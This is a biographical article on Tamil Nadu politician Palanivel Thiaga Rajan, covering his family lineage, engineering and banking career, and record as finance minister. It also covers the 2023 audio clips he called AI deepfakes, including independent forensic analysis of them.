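# Palanivel Thiaga Rajan: engineer, banker and former minister in Tamil Nadu

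## What family, education and career did Thiaga Rajan have before politics?

Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, widely known as PTR, is an Indian politician from Madurai, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. Born in 1966, he trained as an engineer, advised factories in North America and then became a banker. He first stood for election at 50. He was Tamil Nadu's finance minister from 2021 to 2023 and its minister for information technology from 2023 to 2026. He lost his seat in the state assembly by 19,128 votes in May 2026 and has been out of office since (Rashmi, 2026, *PTR Palanivel Thiagarajan*).

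India's constitution divides power between the Union government in New Delhi and the states. The Union handles defence, foreign affairs, the currency and income tax. Each state runs its own police, hospitals, farm policy, land records and local government, and both levels handle education and labour law. A state also passes its own budget, funded by taxes on fuel, alcohol and property sales, its share of the national goods and services tax, and transfers from the Union. Voters elect a state assembly, whose members are called MLAs, and the leader of the majority becomes chief minister and picks the cabinet.

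### The family and its party

Thiaga Rajan's party, the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), descends from the Justice Party. Well-off non-Brahmins founded that party in 1916 in the Madras Presidency, the British province that covered much of southern India, because Brahmins held most of the government posts open to Indians. In 1944 its leader E. V. Ramasamy, known as Periyar, an atheist and a campaigner against caste, renamed it the Dravidar Kazhagam and withdrew it from elections. Followers who wanted to contest elections left in 1949 to found the DMK, which first won the state in 1967. A split in 1972 produced its main rival, the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (AIADMK), and one of the two parties governed the state until May 2026. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, ISAS (2026), counted the state's language, culture and autonomy among the DMK's core commitments. The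 movement's opposition to upper-caste dominance is older than these commitments, though ISAS (2022) described a long argument over whether Dalits, the castes at the bottom of the traditional order, advanced much under the movement.

His grandfather, P. T. Rajan, belonged to the landowning wing of the Justice Party. He studied history at Oxford, qualified as a barrister in London, entered the Madras legislature in 1920 and became a minister in 1930. He was First Minister of the Presidency from 4 April to 24 August 1936. Profiles of his grandson usually call this post "chief minister". The rank was equivalent, but the post had fewer powers than a chief minister has today because, under the British system of the time, the governor controlled finance and the police instead of Indian ministers.

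Thiaga Rajan's grandfather, P. T. Rajan, did not follow Periyar in 1944. He disliked the atheism and the retreat from elections, and he led a rump Justice Party until it dissolved in the late 1950s. The political line from him to the DMK is therefore less direct than it appears in campaign advertising. A. R. Venkatachalapathy, a historian at the Madras Institute of Development Studies, criticised both P. T. Rajan and the DMK in the Economic Times's 2016 profile *Wall Street banker P Thiaga Rajan contests elections from temple town Madurai*. He said that P. T. Rajan walked out just when Periyar was making the party democratic, and that the DMK's leader M. Karunanidhi was keeping a "retrograde strand" of the movement alive by giving seats to such heirs.

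The family's tie to the DMK began with Thiaga Rajan's father, P. T. R. Palanivel Rajan, a lawyer who joined the party and entered the assembly in 1967. He was a visibly devout Hindu in a party of rationalists. He served as Speaker, the assembly's presiding officer, from 1996 to 2001. He then lost his seat by 708 votes after M. K. Alagiri, a son of Karunanidhi and the party's strongman in Madurai, worked against him. In 2006 he returned to the assembly as the member for Madurai Central, and on 13 May became minister for Hindu religious endowments, the department that oversees temples. A week later he died on the train home from Chennai, the state capital.

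Thiaga Rajan calls himself the fourth generation of his family in the Dravidian movement. The first is presumably M. T. Subramania Mudaliar, P. T. Rajan's uncle and an early leader of non-Brahmin politics.

### The seat he turned down

His father's death left Madurai Central vacant, and the party offered Thiaga Rajan the by-election. He was then at Lehman Brothers in the United States, and he declined for personal and professional reasons, according to BusinessLine's *A weighty lineage rests easy on his shoulders* (2016). DMK insiders told HuffPost India (2016) that Karunanidhi, by then chief minister, had telephoned to ask him to take both the seat and his father's place in the cabinet. Thiaga Rajan's wife, Margaret, was pregnant with their second child, and he promised to return by 2011 instead. The insiders said he was ready in 2011, but the party did not want him because Alagiri's quarrel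 with Thiaga Rajan's father had persisted after the father's death.

The Week's *Former 'Lehman' Thiagarajan bets on legacy with his credentials* (2021), a reprint of a profile from his first campaign, gives a different version, in which the job abroad was the obstacle in 2006 and the pregnancy in 2011. But BusinessLine reported that the younger boy was nine in May 2016, and a newspaper interview reported that he was ten in October 2017, so he was born between October 2006 and May 2007. That places the pregnancy in 2006 and makes HuffPost India's account the better one on that point, though its explanation of 2011 still rests on unnamed party sources.

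Thiaga Rajan has given answers that are not entirely consistent about whether his family history amounts to dynastic politics. He told The Week that his father's and grandfather's success was not the reason he entered politics. Yet he told Rediff, for its campaign report *After Lehman Brothers and StanChart, it's DMK time!*, that with such a lineage he had always known he would return, and that only the timing was undecided. He gave his fullest reply in Metroplus' *Unlike a politician* (2017), where he partly accepted the charge. "I am a beneficiary of legacy," he said, but he had made his own money, did not need politics for an income, and would leave if he proved bad at it. He also had a note ready for The Week, written with a cousin in Boston, arguing that every generation of the family had first established itself in another profession.

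This is a decent answer to the complaint that heirs go into politics to live off it, but a much weaker one to the complaint that they get in ahead of people without the family name. The DMK offered him a seat almost immediately after his father died, when his only known political experience was handling his father's campaign funds ten years earlier. In the same Metroplus interview, he described it as his job to "keep the ramp for my sons".

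### Chemical engineering, then people and computers

He went to the Lawrence School at Lovedale, a boarding school in the hills of western Tamil Nadu. Metroplus reported that he had wanted to study commerce and put the family's neglected estates in order, but studied engineering because his father wanted him to. His first degree was in chemical engineering, from the Regional Engineering College at Tiruchirappalli, now the National Institute of Technology. ThePrint's *Wall Street banker sworn in as Tamil Nadu finance minister faces trial* quoted an unnamed batchmate who remembered that he was clever and efficient but not especially studious, and that he owned an Ind Suzuki motorbike.

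*Dr PTR Palanivel Thiaga Rajan*, the CV on his own website, gives the most detailed account of what came next. He moved to the State University of New York at Buffalo and took a master's degree in operations research, which uses mathematics to make the best use of limited resources, for example by working out how many machines to buy, how long a queue will grow or what stock to hold. He specialised in stochastic modelling, which deals with cases where chance decides part of the outcome. He stayed for a doctorate in human factors engineering, also called engineering psychology, which studies what people can perceive, remember and decide so that equipment can be designed to suit them. He also taught at Buffalo, where he met Margaret, a fellow student from a small village in New York State.

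He gives the title of his dissertation as *Individual Differences in Cognitive Processing: Implications for Computer Interface Design*. In June 1991 a doctoral student in Buffalo's industrial engineering department, signing himself Raj Palanivel, asked an internet discussion group for comments on a thesis with nearly the same title. In the post, *Individual Differences* (Palanivel 1991), he mentioned a first degree in engineering and a graduate degree in operations research. The student was almost certainly Thiaga Rajan. Tamils traditionally have no fixed surname, so a man abroad may end up with either his father's name or his own as his surname. This is also why Thiaga Rajan appears elsewhere as P. T. Rajan and P. Thiaga Rajan.

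In his thesis, Palanivel wanted to find out whether a person's mental abilities predict how well they perform general computer tasks, such as managing files and navigating folders, with different kinds of interface. Earlier researchers had mostly compared beginners with experts or studied a single application such as text editing. He planned to build three versions of a system for the same tasks, one each for typing commands, choosing from menus and moving objects directly on the screen. Participants would also take standard tests of cognitive abilities. Someone with strong verbal and reasoning skills but a weak spatial sense might, for instance, do better typing commands than moving icons. If people with different abilities did do better with different interfaces, it would make sense to fit the interface to the user rather than look for one best design.

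To make the comparison, he had to work out which abilities each task demanded. He found the existing methods for this unsatisfactory and devised his own, which he admitted was "ad hoc". He also worried that the results would mean little unless his prototypes, built with a simple Macintosh program, closely resembled real systems. When he wrote the message, he had defended his proposal and designed the experiment but had not yet run it, so the message is evidence only of his plan.

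He expected to finish his doctorate in about six months. Rashmi dates it to 1995, on a page with a disclaimer about its accuracy. Such a delay would not be odd for a student who was already working as a consultant. By his own account, it was in 1995 that he set up his firm and received American permanent residence on national-interest grounds. But his CV gives no date for the degree.

His last degree was an MBA in finance from the Sloan School of Management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He says he earned a perfect grade average and finished in three semesters instead of the usual two years. ThePrint and others report that his teachers included Franco Modigliani, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1985. He took the MBA between his consulting work and his first banking job, so around 2000. The sources for the degree are his own statements and the profiles that repeat them.

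### Ten years in other people's factories

From 1990 to 1994 he worked as an independent consultant in the United States and Canada, for makers of computers, aircraft parts, tyres, food and printed material. In 1995 he founded a practice called ERI, which advised manufacturers on industrial engineering, technology, labour relations and workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees hurt on the job. The work suited his doctorate, because a work station designed for the human body causes fewer injuries and usually increases output. From 1995 to 1999 he also represented the United States on the international standards committee for ergonomics, again by his own account.

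He says ERI billed roughly $500,000 in 1999, its best year, trained teams at more than 30 plants and saved clients between 30 and 80 per cent. The billings suggest a small, healthy practice, but the savings are harder to judge because he does not say what the percentages refer to.

### Eleven years in banking

Thiaga Rajan's CV shows about eleven years in banking, at Lehman Brothers from 2001 to 2008 and at Standard Chartered from 2010 to 2014. Newspapers and conference hosts routinely overstate this as two decades as an investment banker. India GDC's *Dr Palanivel Thiaga Rajan*, a speaker profile from his time as IT minister, gives "over 20 years". *This is our election to win we hope to get 32 seats* (2019), an interview on his own website, gives 20 years at the two banks. HuffPost India, The Week, BusinessLine and ThePrint give similar figures.

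The error probably began with the figure "20+ Years Overseas Career" on his home page, which is true if it includes his degrees and consulting. In the Metroplus interview, he correctly described 20 years in America in which he had studied, lived and worked as a lecturer, consultant and banker. But the inflated version has been on his site since 2019.

In 2001 he joined Lehman Brothers, then a large Wall Street investment bank, in New York. According to the Economic Times, he started on its credit derivatives desk on 11 September, the day of the attack on the World Trade Center, and was among those who got out. He first worked as a trader and joint manager of the bank's relationship loans, which investment banks make to companies for little profit in the hope of winning more lucrative business, such as a takeover or a share issue. His desk managed the risk that these companies would not repay,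 in part by trading credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults.

In 2003 he moved to commercial paper, the short-term IOUs that big companies sell to cover their bills for a few weeks or months. Lehman earned its money as a dealer between the companies and the investors. From 2004 to 2006 he had a planning job in the credit business. He helped decide how much capital and risk each desk and trader should have, tracked their performance and worked on the formulas for their pay. He also lists helping to set up a Lehman commercial bank in Utah and prepare the firm's expansion into India.

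On his CV, Thiaga Rajan calls himself a "patent holder" and cites US patent 20060253386. That number belongs to a published application, *Methods and Systems for Providing Structured Loan Commitment Transactions* (Rothman and Rajan, 2006), and the date he gives, 28 April 2006, is its filing date. Published American applications have numbers that begin with the year of publication, while granted patents get a separate serial number. It is unclear whether the patent office ever granted this one. Either way, he would be an inventor and not the owner, because the application assigns the rights to Lehman Brothers Inc. The rights appear to have passed later to Barclays Capital, whose parent bought Lehman's American business in 2008.

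A company that will need a loan next year would like to lock in the spread it pays today, meaning the extra interest that lenders charge for the risk of lending to it. Spreads for future loans are usually higher than current ones. Suppose the company pays one percentage point over the benchmark now, and lenders want 1.4 points for a loan that starts in a year. Under Rothman and Rajan's scheme, the lender promises the future loan at one point. In return, on the day it hands over the money, the lender may charge either a fixed rate agreed at the outset or a floating rate of the benchmark plus one point. It takes the fixed rate if interest rates have fallen in the meantime and the floating rate if they have risen. The value of that choice covers the missing 0.4 points. The inventors wanted the loan kept below a tenth of the borrower's total debt, so that the company would not have to disclose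 it and the market would not react.

After his father's death he moved to Mumbai, where he was head of "offshore capital markets" at Lehman Brothers from 2006 to 2008. Lehman had begun to shift work out of its expensive offices in New York, London and Hong Kong. His teams did research and helped design and trade financial products for desks in those cities. He says they had 300 professionals, mostly graduates of India's elite technical and management institutes. They were only part of Lehman's presence in the country. Risk.net reported in *Lehman Brothers appoints new Indian head* that Tarun Jotwani, who came over from Europe, was chairman and chief executive of Lehman Brothers India.

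Thiaga Rajan told the Economic Times that he addressed a staff of 480 from the top of the trading floor on 15 September 2008, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy. (His CV gives 300, but that figure may include only professionals.) He recalled promising not to leave the building until all of them had been taken care of. He had always told them that they were capitalists and that the best man wins, but now he said "We are all socialists today" and asked them to protect the weakest in return.

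On his CV he says he was the sole resident director of two Indian Lehman companies and steered them through the following weeks until the Japanese bank Nomura bought them and guaranteed the jobs. FinanceAsia named three companies in the Mumbai suburb of Powai that Nomura was buying, and two of them, Lehman Brothers Financial Services (India) and Lehman Brothers Structured Finance Services, match the initials he gives. About 3,000 employees came with the purchase, 1,200 of them in information technology, according to Business Standard's *Nomura to acquire Lehman's India operations*. The sale is well documented, but the directorships, the speech and his claim that he alone stayed through the bankruptcy and then left by choice all come from him.

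The CV lists nothing between October 2008 and 2010. In 2010 he joined Standard Chartered, a British bank that does most of its business in Asia and Africa, as a managing director in Singapore. He worked on strategy for its capital markets arm for a year. From 2011 to 2014 he ran a sales business as "Global Head of TBFX, E-Commerce & Money Markets". TBFX stands for transaction banking foreign exchange. When a company pays a supplier abroad, its bank moves the money and converts the currency, taking a small margin on the conversion. The money-markets side took in large short-term deposits, which the bank used to fund itself.

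He reports more than $400 million in foreign-exchange revenue. He says automated currency trades rose from none to 50,000 a month, and annual revenue from them rose from $3 million to over $100 million. He also reports that the short-term funds raised for the bank grew from about $130 billion to more than $170 billion, with a margin above $250 million. The "650+ Million USD" of business on his home page looks like the sum of the $400 million and the $250 million. These are the results of whole divisions in a bank that was already growing, and no outside source shows how much of the growth he was responsible for.

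The "TBFX" in his job title is slightly puzzling, because CorporateTreasurer's *Standard Chartered announces Jocelyn Tan as head of new division* described TBFX as a new joint venture between two divisions of the bank in 2021, seven years after he had left. He also describes his job as spanning those two divisions, so the discrepancy is probably only in the name. The bank may well have used the abbreviation informally for the same work before it created a formal unit.

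He left Standard Chartered in 2014. M. K. Stalin, Karunanidhi's younger son, had just taken control of the DMK in Madurai from Alagiri. HuffPost India reported that with Alagiri gone, the party called Thiaga Rajan home.

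## How did he become finance minister, and what did he do in that post?

Thiaga Rajan stood for Madurai Central, his father's old seat, in May 2016 and won it with 42.55 per cent of the vote. During the campaign he had told BusinessLine that he needed to win his seat and needed the DMK to win both the state and the city council. He was confident that with all three victories he could solve many of Madurai's structural problems. But the AIADMK kept power in the state, and he spent his first five years as an opposition MLA.

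He had promised a master plan to restore Madurai to its ancient glory, noticeably better lives for his voters and a changed city within ten years, but all of this depended on the three victories. He said parts of Madurai reminded him of Kibera, a slum in Nairobi, and mentioned an old woman who had to walk a kilometre to a toilet.

He ran the constituency a little like a bank's customer service department. His 2016 campaign had a call centre, an instant survey that voters answered with a missed call, and software that logged each complaint and who had made it. He kept a call centre as MLA and published reports on his work, usually every six months. The counter on Palanivel Thiaga Rajan's website stands at more than 4,100 complaints resolved, but without the number received there is no way to work out a success rate. In an open letter of May 2026, which South First's *DMK leader Dr P Thiaga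 Rajan announces break from public life* (2026) summarised, he also listed over 250 projects paid for from his MLA's development fund and about Rs 15 crore in corporate donations. (A crore is ten million, so that is 150 million rupees.)

In 2021 he won again with 49.47 per cent of the vote. Galatta reported a margin of over 34,000 votes. This time the DMK also won the state election.

### The party's online campaign

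By then he had spent four years building the DMK's IT Wing, which handles the party's online campaigning. He became its founding secretary in June 2017 and says he recruited more than 150,000 office-bearers across the state. The wing ran the DMK's online campaign in the 2019 national election and added television and print in 2021. He credits its "online dominance" with supporting both victories. It may well have helped, but the AIADMK's leader, J. Jayalalithaa, had died in December 2016, and by 2021 the party had been in office for ten years. He remained the wing's secretary for his first eight months as a minister and handed the role to T. R. B. Rajaa, another DMK MLA, in January 2022.

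### What he found in May 2021

Stalin made him minister for finance and human resources management on 7 May 2021. He was an obvious choice, as a former banker who already spoke for the party on budgets. The human resources role covered the state's own employees, whose pay and pensions affect its finances. Salaries, pensions and interest took 70 per cent of the state's revenue in 2020-21, according to *Tamil Nadu Budget Analysis 2022-23* by PRS Legislative Research, an independent group that studies Indian legislatures and budgets.

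The revenue deficit is the gap between a government's day-to-day spending and its income other than borrowing. The fiscal deficit also includes spending on roads, buildings and other assets, and roughly equals what the government has to borrow in the year. Indian financial years run from April to March.

On 9 August he published a white paper on the state's finances since 2006. In it, the Tamil Nadu government (2021) reported that the state had run a revenue surplus in five of the seven years to March 2013 and a deficit in every year since. The deficit was Rs 35,909 crore in 2019-20, before the pandemic, and Rs 61,320 crore in 2020-21, according to preliminary accounts. In 2017-18 and 2018-19 it was about 1.5 per cent of the state's economy, compared with an average of 0.1 per cent for all states.

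Much of the trouble came from weak revenue. The state's own taxes had fallen from 8.48 per cent of its economy in 2006-07 to 5.46 per cent in 2020-21. The state therefore spent a growing share of its borrowing on running costs. Revenue deficits accounted for 52 per cent of the fiscal deficit between 2016 and 2021, up from 15 per cent in the previous five years.

The white paper is most useful for showing what the headline deficits left out. The previous government had stayed within its legal limit in some years partly by postponing subsidies for food, buses and co-operatives to the next year. Between 2016 and 2021 it also covered Rs 39,071 crore of the fiscal deficit from its cash balances and from the Public Account, which holds money the state owes to others, such as provident fund savings. Its loan guarantees, nearly all for power and transport companies, had almost doubled in a year to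 Rs 91,818 crore.

The white paper also gave the public debt as Rs 263,976 per family, which is somewhat misleading. That figure is the debt the state expected to have in March 2022, Rs 570,189 crore, divided among 21.6 million families. The debt in March 2021 was Rs 485,503 crore, or about Rs 225,000 per family.

Swarajya, a right-leaning magazine, saw the paper as an "obvious snipe" at the AIADMK. Thiaga Rajan wrote that he had left out the causes of the decline to avoid any perception of a political motive. But he had blamed most of the state's problems in the previous sentence on poor governance, "especially over the last seven years", throughout which the AIADMK had governed.

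His own tables support a reasonable defence of the AIADMK. From 2011 to 2019 it kept the fiscal deficit below 3 per cent of the economy in every year but one, when it took over the state power company's debts with the Union's permission. The state's economy also grew faster than India's in both AIADMK terms. The postponed subsidies weaken the argument about deficits but not the one about growth. Thiaga Rajan blamed the Union government for part of the slowdown, because it withdrew most banknotes in 2016, rushed in the goods and services tax (GST) in 2017 and locked the country down at short notice in 2020.

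He concluded that the state had to raise more revenue, because a new government with promises to keep could hardly cut spending. He denied that the paper was an excuse for dropping those promises. Four days later, in his first budget, he cut the tax on petrol by three rupees a litre, at an estimated cost of Rs 1,160 crore a year, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Tamil Nadu Budget Analysis 2021-22*.

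### The best improvement in the state's history?

In the 2026 letter, quoted by The News Minute (2026), he claimed "the best fiscal improvement in the history of Tamil Nadu". He cited two consecutive years of massive cuts in the revenue deficit and lower borrowing in rupee terms. The deficits below come from the national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), in its *State Finances Audit Report, Tamil Nadu for the year ended March 2023*. The borrowing figures come from PRS Legislative Research's yearly analyses, including its *Tamil Nadu Budget Analysis 2023-24*. Amounts are in crores of rupees.

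| Year | Revenue deficit | Share of state economy | Gross borrowing | Borrowing minus repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-20 (before Covid) | 35,909 | 2.06% | 66,774 | 48,908 |
| 2020-21 (before he took office) | 62,326 | 3.49% | 102,867 | 86,638 |
| 2021-22 | 46,538 | 2.25% | 104,485 | 84,748 |
| 2022-23 | 36,215 | 1.53% | 101,062 | 73,958 |

The deficit fell in both years, by 42 per cent in all. When he presented his last budget in March 2023, the government put the fall at 52 per cent (Jacob, *Tamil Nadu revenue deficit down 52%, says budget hailing welfare measures*), but that figure relied on an estimate for 2022-23 that proved about Rs 5,700 crore too low. No other two-year improvement since 2006 is nearly as large, but the white paper's tables start in that year, so they can't show whether it is the best in the state's history.

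He also started from the worst year in those tables. In rupees, he brought the deficit back to roughly its 2019-20 level under the AIADMK, which he had treated in the white paper as proof of decline. As a share of the economy, which had grown since then, the deficit was about a quarter lower.

The borrowing claim is true only of net borrowing, which subtracts repayments. Gross borrowing rose slightly in his first year and fell in his second. Net borrowing fell in both years, though in 2022-23 it was still about 50 per cent higher than before the pandemic.

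His own part in this is harder to judge. The economy was recovering across India. In 2021-22 the state's output grew by 16 per cent before adjusting for inflation, and India's by 18 per cent. The revenue deficit that year was Rs 12,155 crore smaller than he had budgeted, and the state's share of Union taxes was Rs 10,311 crore larger. Tax collection showed little sign of improving in his first year. The state's own tax revenue was 3 per cent below budget and equal to 5.9 per cent of its economy, the same share as in the Covid year.

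His second year looks better. The state's own tax revenue rose to 6.4 per cent of its economy, which brought in roughly Rs 10,000 crore more than growth alone would have. This is the best evidence that his reforms worked, although some of the rise may reflect things he did not control, such as better GST collection across the country.

An accounting change also makes that second year look better than it was. When GST replaced many state taxes in 2017, the Union promised that for five years it would make up the shortfall if a state's GST revenue grew by less than 14 per cent a year. In 2020-21 and 2021-22 it paid part of this compensation as loans, which were to be repaid from a special national levy and did not count as state revenue. In 2022-23 it paid all of it as grants, which did count as revenue. If the loans are also counted as revenue, the three deficits become about Rs 56,100 crore,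 Rs 38,400 crore and Rs 36,200 crore. Nearly all of the improvement then falls in the first year, when the recovery was strongest.

Thiaga Rajan probably deserves more credit for restraining spending than for raising revenue. Day-to-day spending grew in rupees but fell from 13.2 to 11.8 per cent of the economy over the two years. Part of the fall came from the end of Covid relief, and part from departments spending less than their budgets allowed. In 2022-23 the state spent 64 per cent less than planned on housing and 49 per cent less on water and sanitation, according to PRS Legislative Research. Awkwardly for a party founded on social justice, the state also spent 39 per cent less than planned on welfare for disadvantaged castes and minorities in 2021-22.

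Total debt barely changed as a share of the economy, from 28.7 per cent in March 2021 to 28.6 per cent two years later. The CAG acknowledged that the revenue deficit had fallen but doubted that the state would eliminate it by 2023-24, as state law required.

Thiaga Rajan's last budget included Rs 7,000 crore for a new payment of Rs 1,000 a month to women who head eligible households. He left the finance ministry that May, and by the following February his successor expected a deficit of Rs 44,907 crore, a fifth more than Thiaga Rajan had budgeted. In June 2026 the new TVK government published its own white paper, which put the revenue deficit at Rs 78,324 crore, according to South First's *Five weeks into power, Tamil Nadu government's White Paper raises questions* (2026). M. A. Siddique, the state's top finance official, told reporters that the situation at the time of the 2021 white paper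 "was bad. It is worse now" (The Week, 2026). Most of that deterioration came after Thiaga Rajan had left the post, though his budget introduced the monthly payment.

He replies to critics who call such schemes populism that many of them are investments. Galatta reported his argument that school meals appear in the accounts as running costs, although he regards them as capital spending on human beings. The argument is reasonable, but it also weakens the revenue deficit as a measure of a state's finances, and that is the measure he favours. If school meals are an investment, the revenue deficit exaggerates how badly a state is doing, and this applies to the AIADMK's time in office as much as to his own.

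### The states' power over tax

Compensation was one reason the GST Council mattered so much to his budgets. The Union and the states agree on the tax's rates and rules in the Council. The Union finance minister chairs it and each state sends a minister. The Union holds one-third of the votes, the states share two-thirds, and a decision needs three-quarters, according to *GST Council* (2023) in the government magazine New India Samachar. The states therefore cannot pass anything without the Union, even if they all agree. The Union needs the support of 20 of the 31 states and territories if all of them vote, so 12 can block it.

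Thiaga Rajan attended his first GST Council meeting on 28 May 2021. Deccan Herald's *TN's Finance Minister harps on federalism in GST Council meet* reported that he told the Union government not to act as a "begrudging donor" and reminded it that there is no Union without the states. He argued that GST had concentrated power in New Delhi without producing the growth its supporters had promised, and that the Council was turning into a rubber stamp. He also wanted bigger states to have more votes. Tamil Nadu, with some 77 million people, has the same vote as Goa, with about 1.5 million.

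His manner drew as much attention as his argument. Republic World's *GST Council becoming 'rubber stamp authority' says TN FM Thiagarajan; faces backlash* (2021) described many accusations the next day that he had been disrespectful to other states and their leaders. His complaint about votes was bound to cause trouble, because small states had also given up taxing powers and stood to lose influence under his proposal.

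That September he missed the Council's first in-person meeting in more than a year, in Lucknow. Thiaga Rajan (2021) explained in a written statement that he had made commitments in his constituency before the invitation arrived. The absence was still awkward for someone who complained that the Council did not listen to states. In the same statement he proposed a panel of economists, lawyers and scholars to work out Tamil Nadu's position on a new fiscal settlement with the Union, according to The Rising Sun's *GST Row*.

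In May 2022 the Supreme Court held, in a case about tax on ocean freight, that the GST Council's recommendations do not bind the Union or the states. Thiaga Rajan tweeted that he had been saying this since his first meeting, as Firstpost's *Supreme Court says Centre, states not bound to recommendations of GST Council* (2022) reported. According to Scroll, the Union finance ministry replied that the ruling contained nothing new and that the Council had voted only once and had made more than a thousand other decisions by consensus.

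The ministry was right about the law. Drabu (2023), in *The Goods and Services Tax Council*, explained that the Council's decisions were only ever recommendations, so that it would not take over the powers of Parliament and the state legislatures. But the consensus is weaker evidence than the ministry suggested, since states that cannot win a vote without the Union have little reason to call one. The economist Arvind Virmani raised a more serious objection to the states' freedom, that the idea of a single national tax would end if each state set its own rates.

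Thiaga Rajan also sat on two ministerial groups under the Council, one on GST systems and the other on casinos, race courses and online gaming, according to India GDC. At his last Council meeting, in February 2023, ministers discussed a tribunal for GST appeals. He said afterwards that several states opposed having a tribunal only at the national level, according to DT Next's *Setting up of GST Appellate Tribunal discussed in council meet*.

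In the 2026 letter he wrote that his contributions to the Council "have been cited in landmark court judgements on GST". The News Minute and South First both repeated the claim without naming a judgment, and it remains unconfirmed. The 2022 ruling supports his view of the Council, but that does not mean the judges cited him.

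## Why was he moved from finance to information technology in May 2023?

On 11 May 2023 Stalin moved Thiaga Rajan from finance to information technology and gave the finance ministry to Thangam Thennarasu, who had been industries minister. People in Tamil Nadu had been arguing for three weeks over two recordings in which a voice said to be Thiaga Rajan's criticised his own party. He said they were fabricated with AI. The recordings are the most likely reason for the timing of the move, although he also had few friends in the cabinet. Stalin cited only "administrative reasons".

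### Two clips in six days

K. Annamalai, who led India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in Tamil Nadu, began a campaign against the DMK on 14 April. In what he called the "DMK Files", he alleged that its leaders, some of them Stalin's relatives, had accumulated assets of 1.34 trillion rupees, according to ThePrint's *Stalin breaks silence on ‘PTR audio clips’ in YouTube show*.

The first clip, 26 seconds long and of poor quality, appeared on 19 April. South First's *PTR responds* (2023) traced it to Savukku Shankar, a whistleblower with a large online following, and reported that Annamalai then spread it with transcripts in English and Tamil. Annamalai said the clip was of Thiaga Rajan telling a journalist that Stalin's son Udhayanidhi, the sports minister, and son-in-law V. Sabareesan had amassed Rs 30,000 crore in a year. Thiaga Rajan denies saying this, and the allegation about the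 money remains unproven.

He replied on 22 April with a two-page statement, which The News Minute (2023) printed in full. He called the clip "malicious" and "fabricated" and complained that newspapers were reporting third-hand information from an unknown source. He wrote that his opponents had failed to make him a villain and were now presenting him as "a reluctant whistle-blower", when he owed everything in his public life to Stalin. He also said he had been presenting his departments' spending plans to the assembly when the clip went online. That explains why he was slow to respond, but not whether he had said the words earlier.

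He published two images with the statement, describing them as "publicly available technical analysis" showing that the clip was not authentic. The Federal (2023) attributed them to "the forensic department", but he named no author in his statement. According to South First's *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio a ‘deepfake’* (2023), the images were meant to show that someone had joined audio snippets from different occasions.

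Annamalai answered at once that the analysis came from the DMK's IT Wing, which Thiaga Rajan used to run, and asked why Thiaga Rajan didn't order an independent test. The next day he challenged Thiaga Rajan to produce a similar clip in Annamalai's voice. He proposed that court-supervised investigators then examine both clips and that both men give voice samples. The challenge was clever but a weak test, because success would have shown that such a forgery was possible, which was already fairly clear, and failure would have shown only that Thiaga Rajan couldn't make one.

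On 25 April Annamalai released a second clip, 56 seconds long and much clearer. Scroll reported that the voice complained about how the DMK was run and praised the BJP for its rule of "one person, one post". Thiaga Rajan had said that his first statement would be his only one, but he answered on 26 April with a video of almost five minutes. He showed deepfakes of the BJP politician Manoj Tiwari, Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and argued that if a machine could produce such convincing video, it could certainly produce audio. He "strongly and specifically" denied having spoken the words to anyone, in person or by telephone, and blamed a "blackmail gang" that wanted to divide the party.

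His defence was weaker against the second clip. The two images concerned only the first clip, and the deepfakes in the video showed only that such forgery was possible. He also never settled on how the forgers had worked. Joining pieces of real speech requires only an ordinary audio editor, whereas a voice clone is entirely synthetic, and the two methods leave different traces.

### Three teams test the recordings

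The best evidence on the clips comes from Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023). The magazine gave both clips to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, through which the human rights organisation WITNESS connects journalists with forensic specialists. Three teams examined the clips independently.

| Team | Method | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
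| DeepMedia, a company that generates and detects AI media | Human evaluation, then its own detection software | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic, with 87 per cent confidence |
| University of Naples Federico II, six researchers | Comparison with 50 minutes of his speeches | Authentic at first, then less like him, possibly because of noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | Its own software and human experts | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

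The Naples team, led by Luisa Verdoliva, took clean recordings of three speeches from YouTube, including one at the Oxford Union. It then measured how much the voice in each part of a clip differed from the voice in the speeches, and counted the part as authentic if the difference was below a set threshold. Judging by their explanations, the two companies looked mainly for signs that a machine had produced the speech. A good human mimic might therefore have passed their tests but would have had more trouble with the Naples test.

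DeepMedia's chief executive, Rijul Gupta, said it would have been extremely difficult to produce southern Indian English of that quality with any text-to-speech system of the time. His team also found no sign that software had converted one person's voice into another's. Reality Defender noted broken sentences, filler words and changes of emotion that were hard to fake. These were good arguments in 2023 but would be much weaker for a clip made today. About a year later, GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide for investigative journalists, reported that a minute of someone's speech and a tool costing five dollars a month could be enough for a convincing fake.

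DeepMedia's 87 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often its software is right about speakers like Thiaga Rajan. It is more persuasive that three teams using different methods agreed on the second clip, which is probably genuine. The first clip is unresolved, because one team thought it was very likely fake, one could not decide, and one found a partial match. The Quint's *'Blame it on AI'* later wrote that the analysts could not conclude anything about the first clip, but this omits the "very likely fake" verdict, which was the most favourable to Thiaga Rajan.

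The claim about the Rs 30,000 crore is on the first clip, so the tests support the view that he complained privately about his party but are much weaker evidence that he accused anyone of corruption. Even if the voice is his, the recordings could still have been cut misleadingly. On 12 May Annamalai said that his tape was an hour long, according to South First's *Annamalai challenges MK Stalin to sue him over ‘audio leak’ of PTR* (2023). If so, the public had heard at most 82 seconds of it.

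### Why a noisy recording is hard to judge

Detection software learns to tell real speech from synthetic speech by comparing many examples of each. The difference often lies in fine detail, such as slightly unnatural transitions between sounds. Phones and messaging apps compress audio by discarding detail that listeners will hardly miss, and they can lose small pieces of the audio in transmission. Background noise hides more of the detail. All of this may hide signs of forgery or create similar signs in a real recording.

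*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) found that detectors generally made fewer errors on longer and cleaner samples, and that the few real recordings the system wrongly flagged in one test had much poorer sound. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) attributed the problem to a mismatch between the clean speech used to train detectors and the noisy speech they encounter in use. Length was probably not the main difficulty with the first clip, which ran for 26 seconds, because most detection methods work on pieces of three or four seconds, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (2026).

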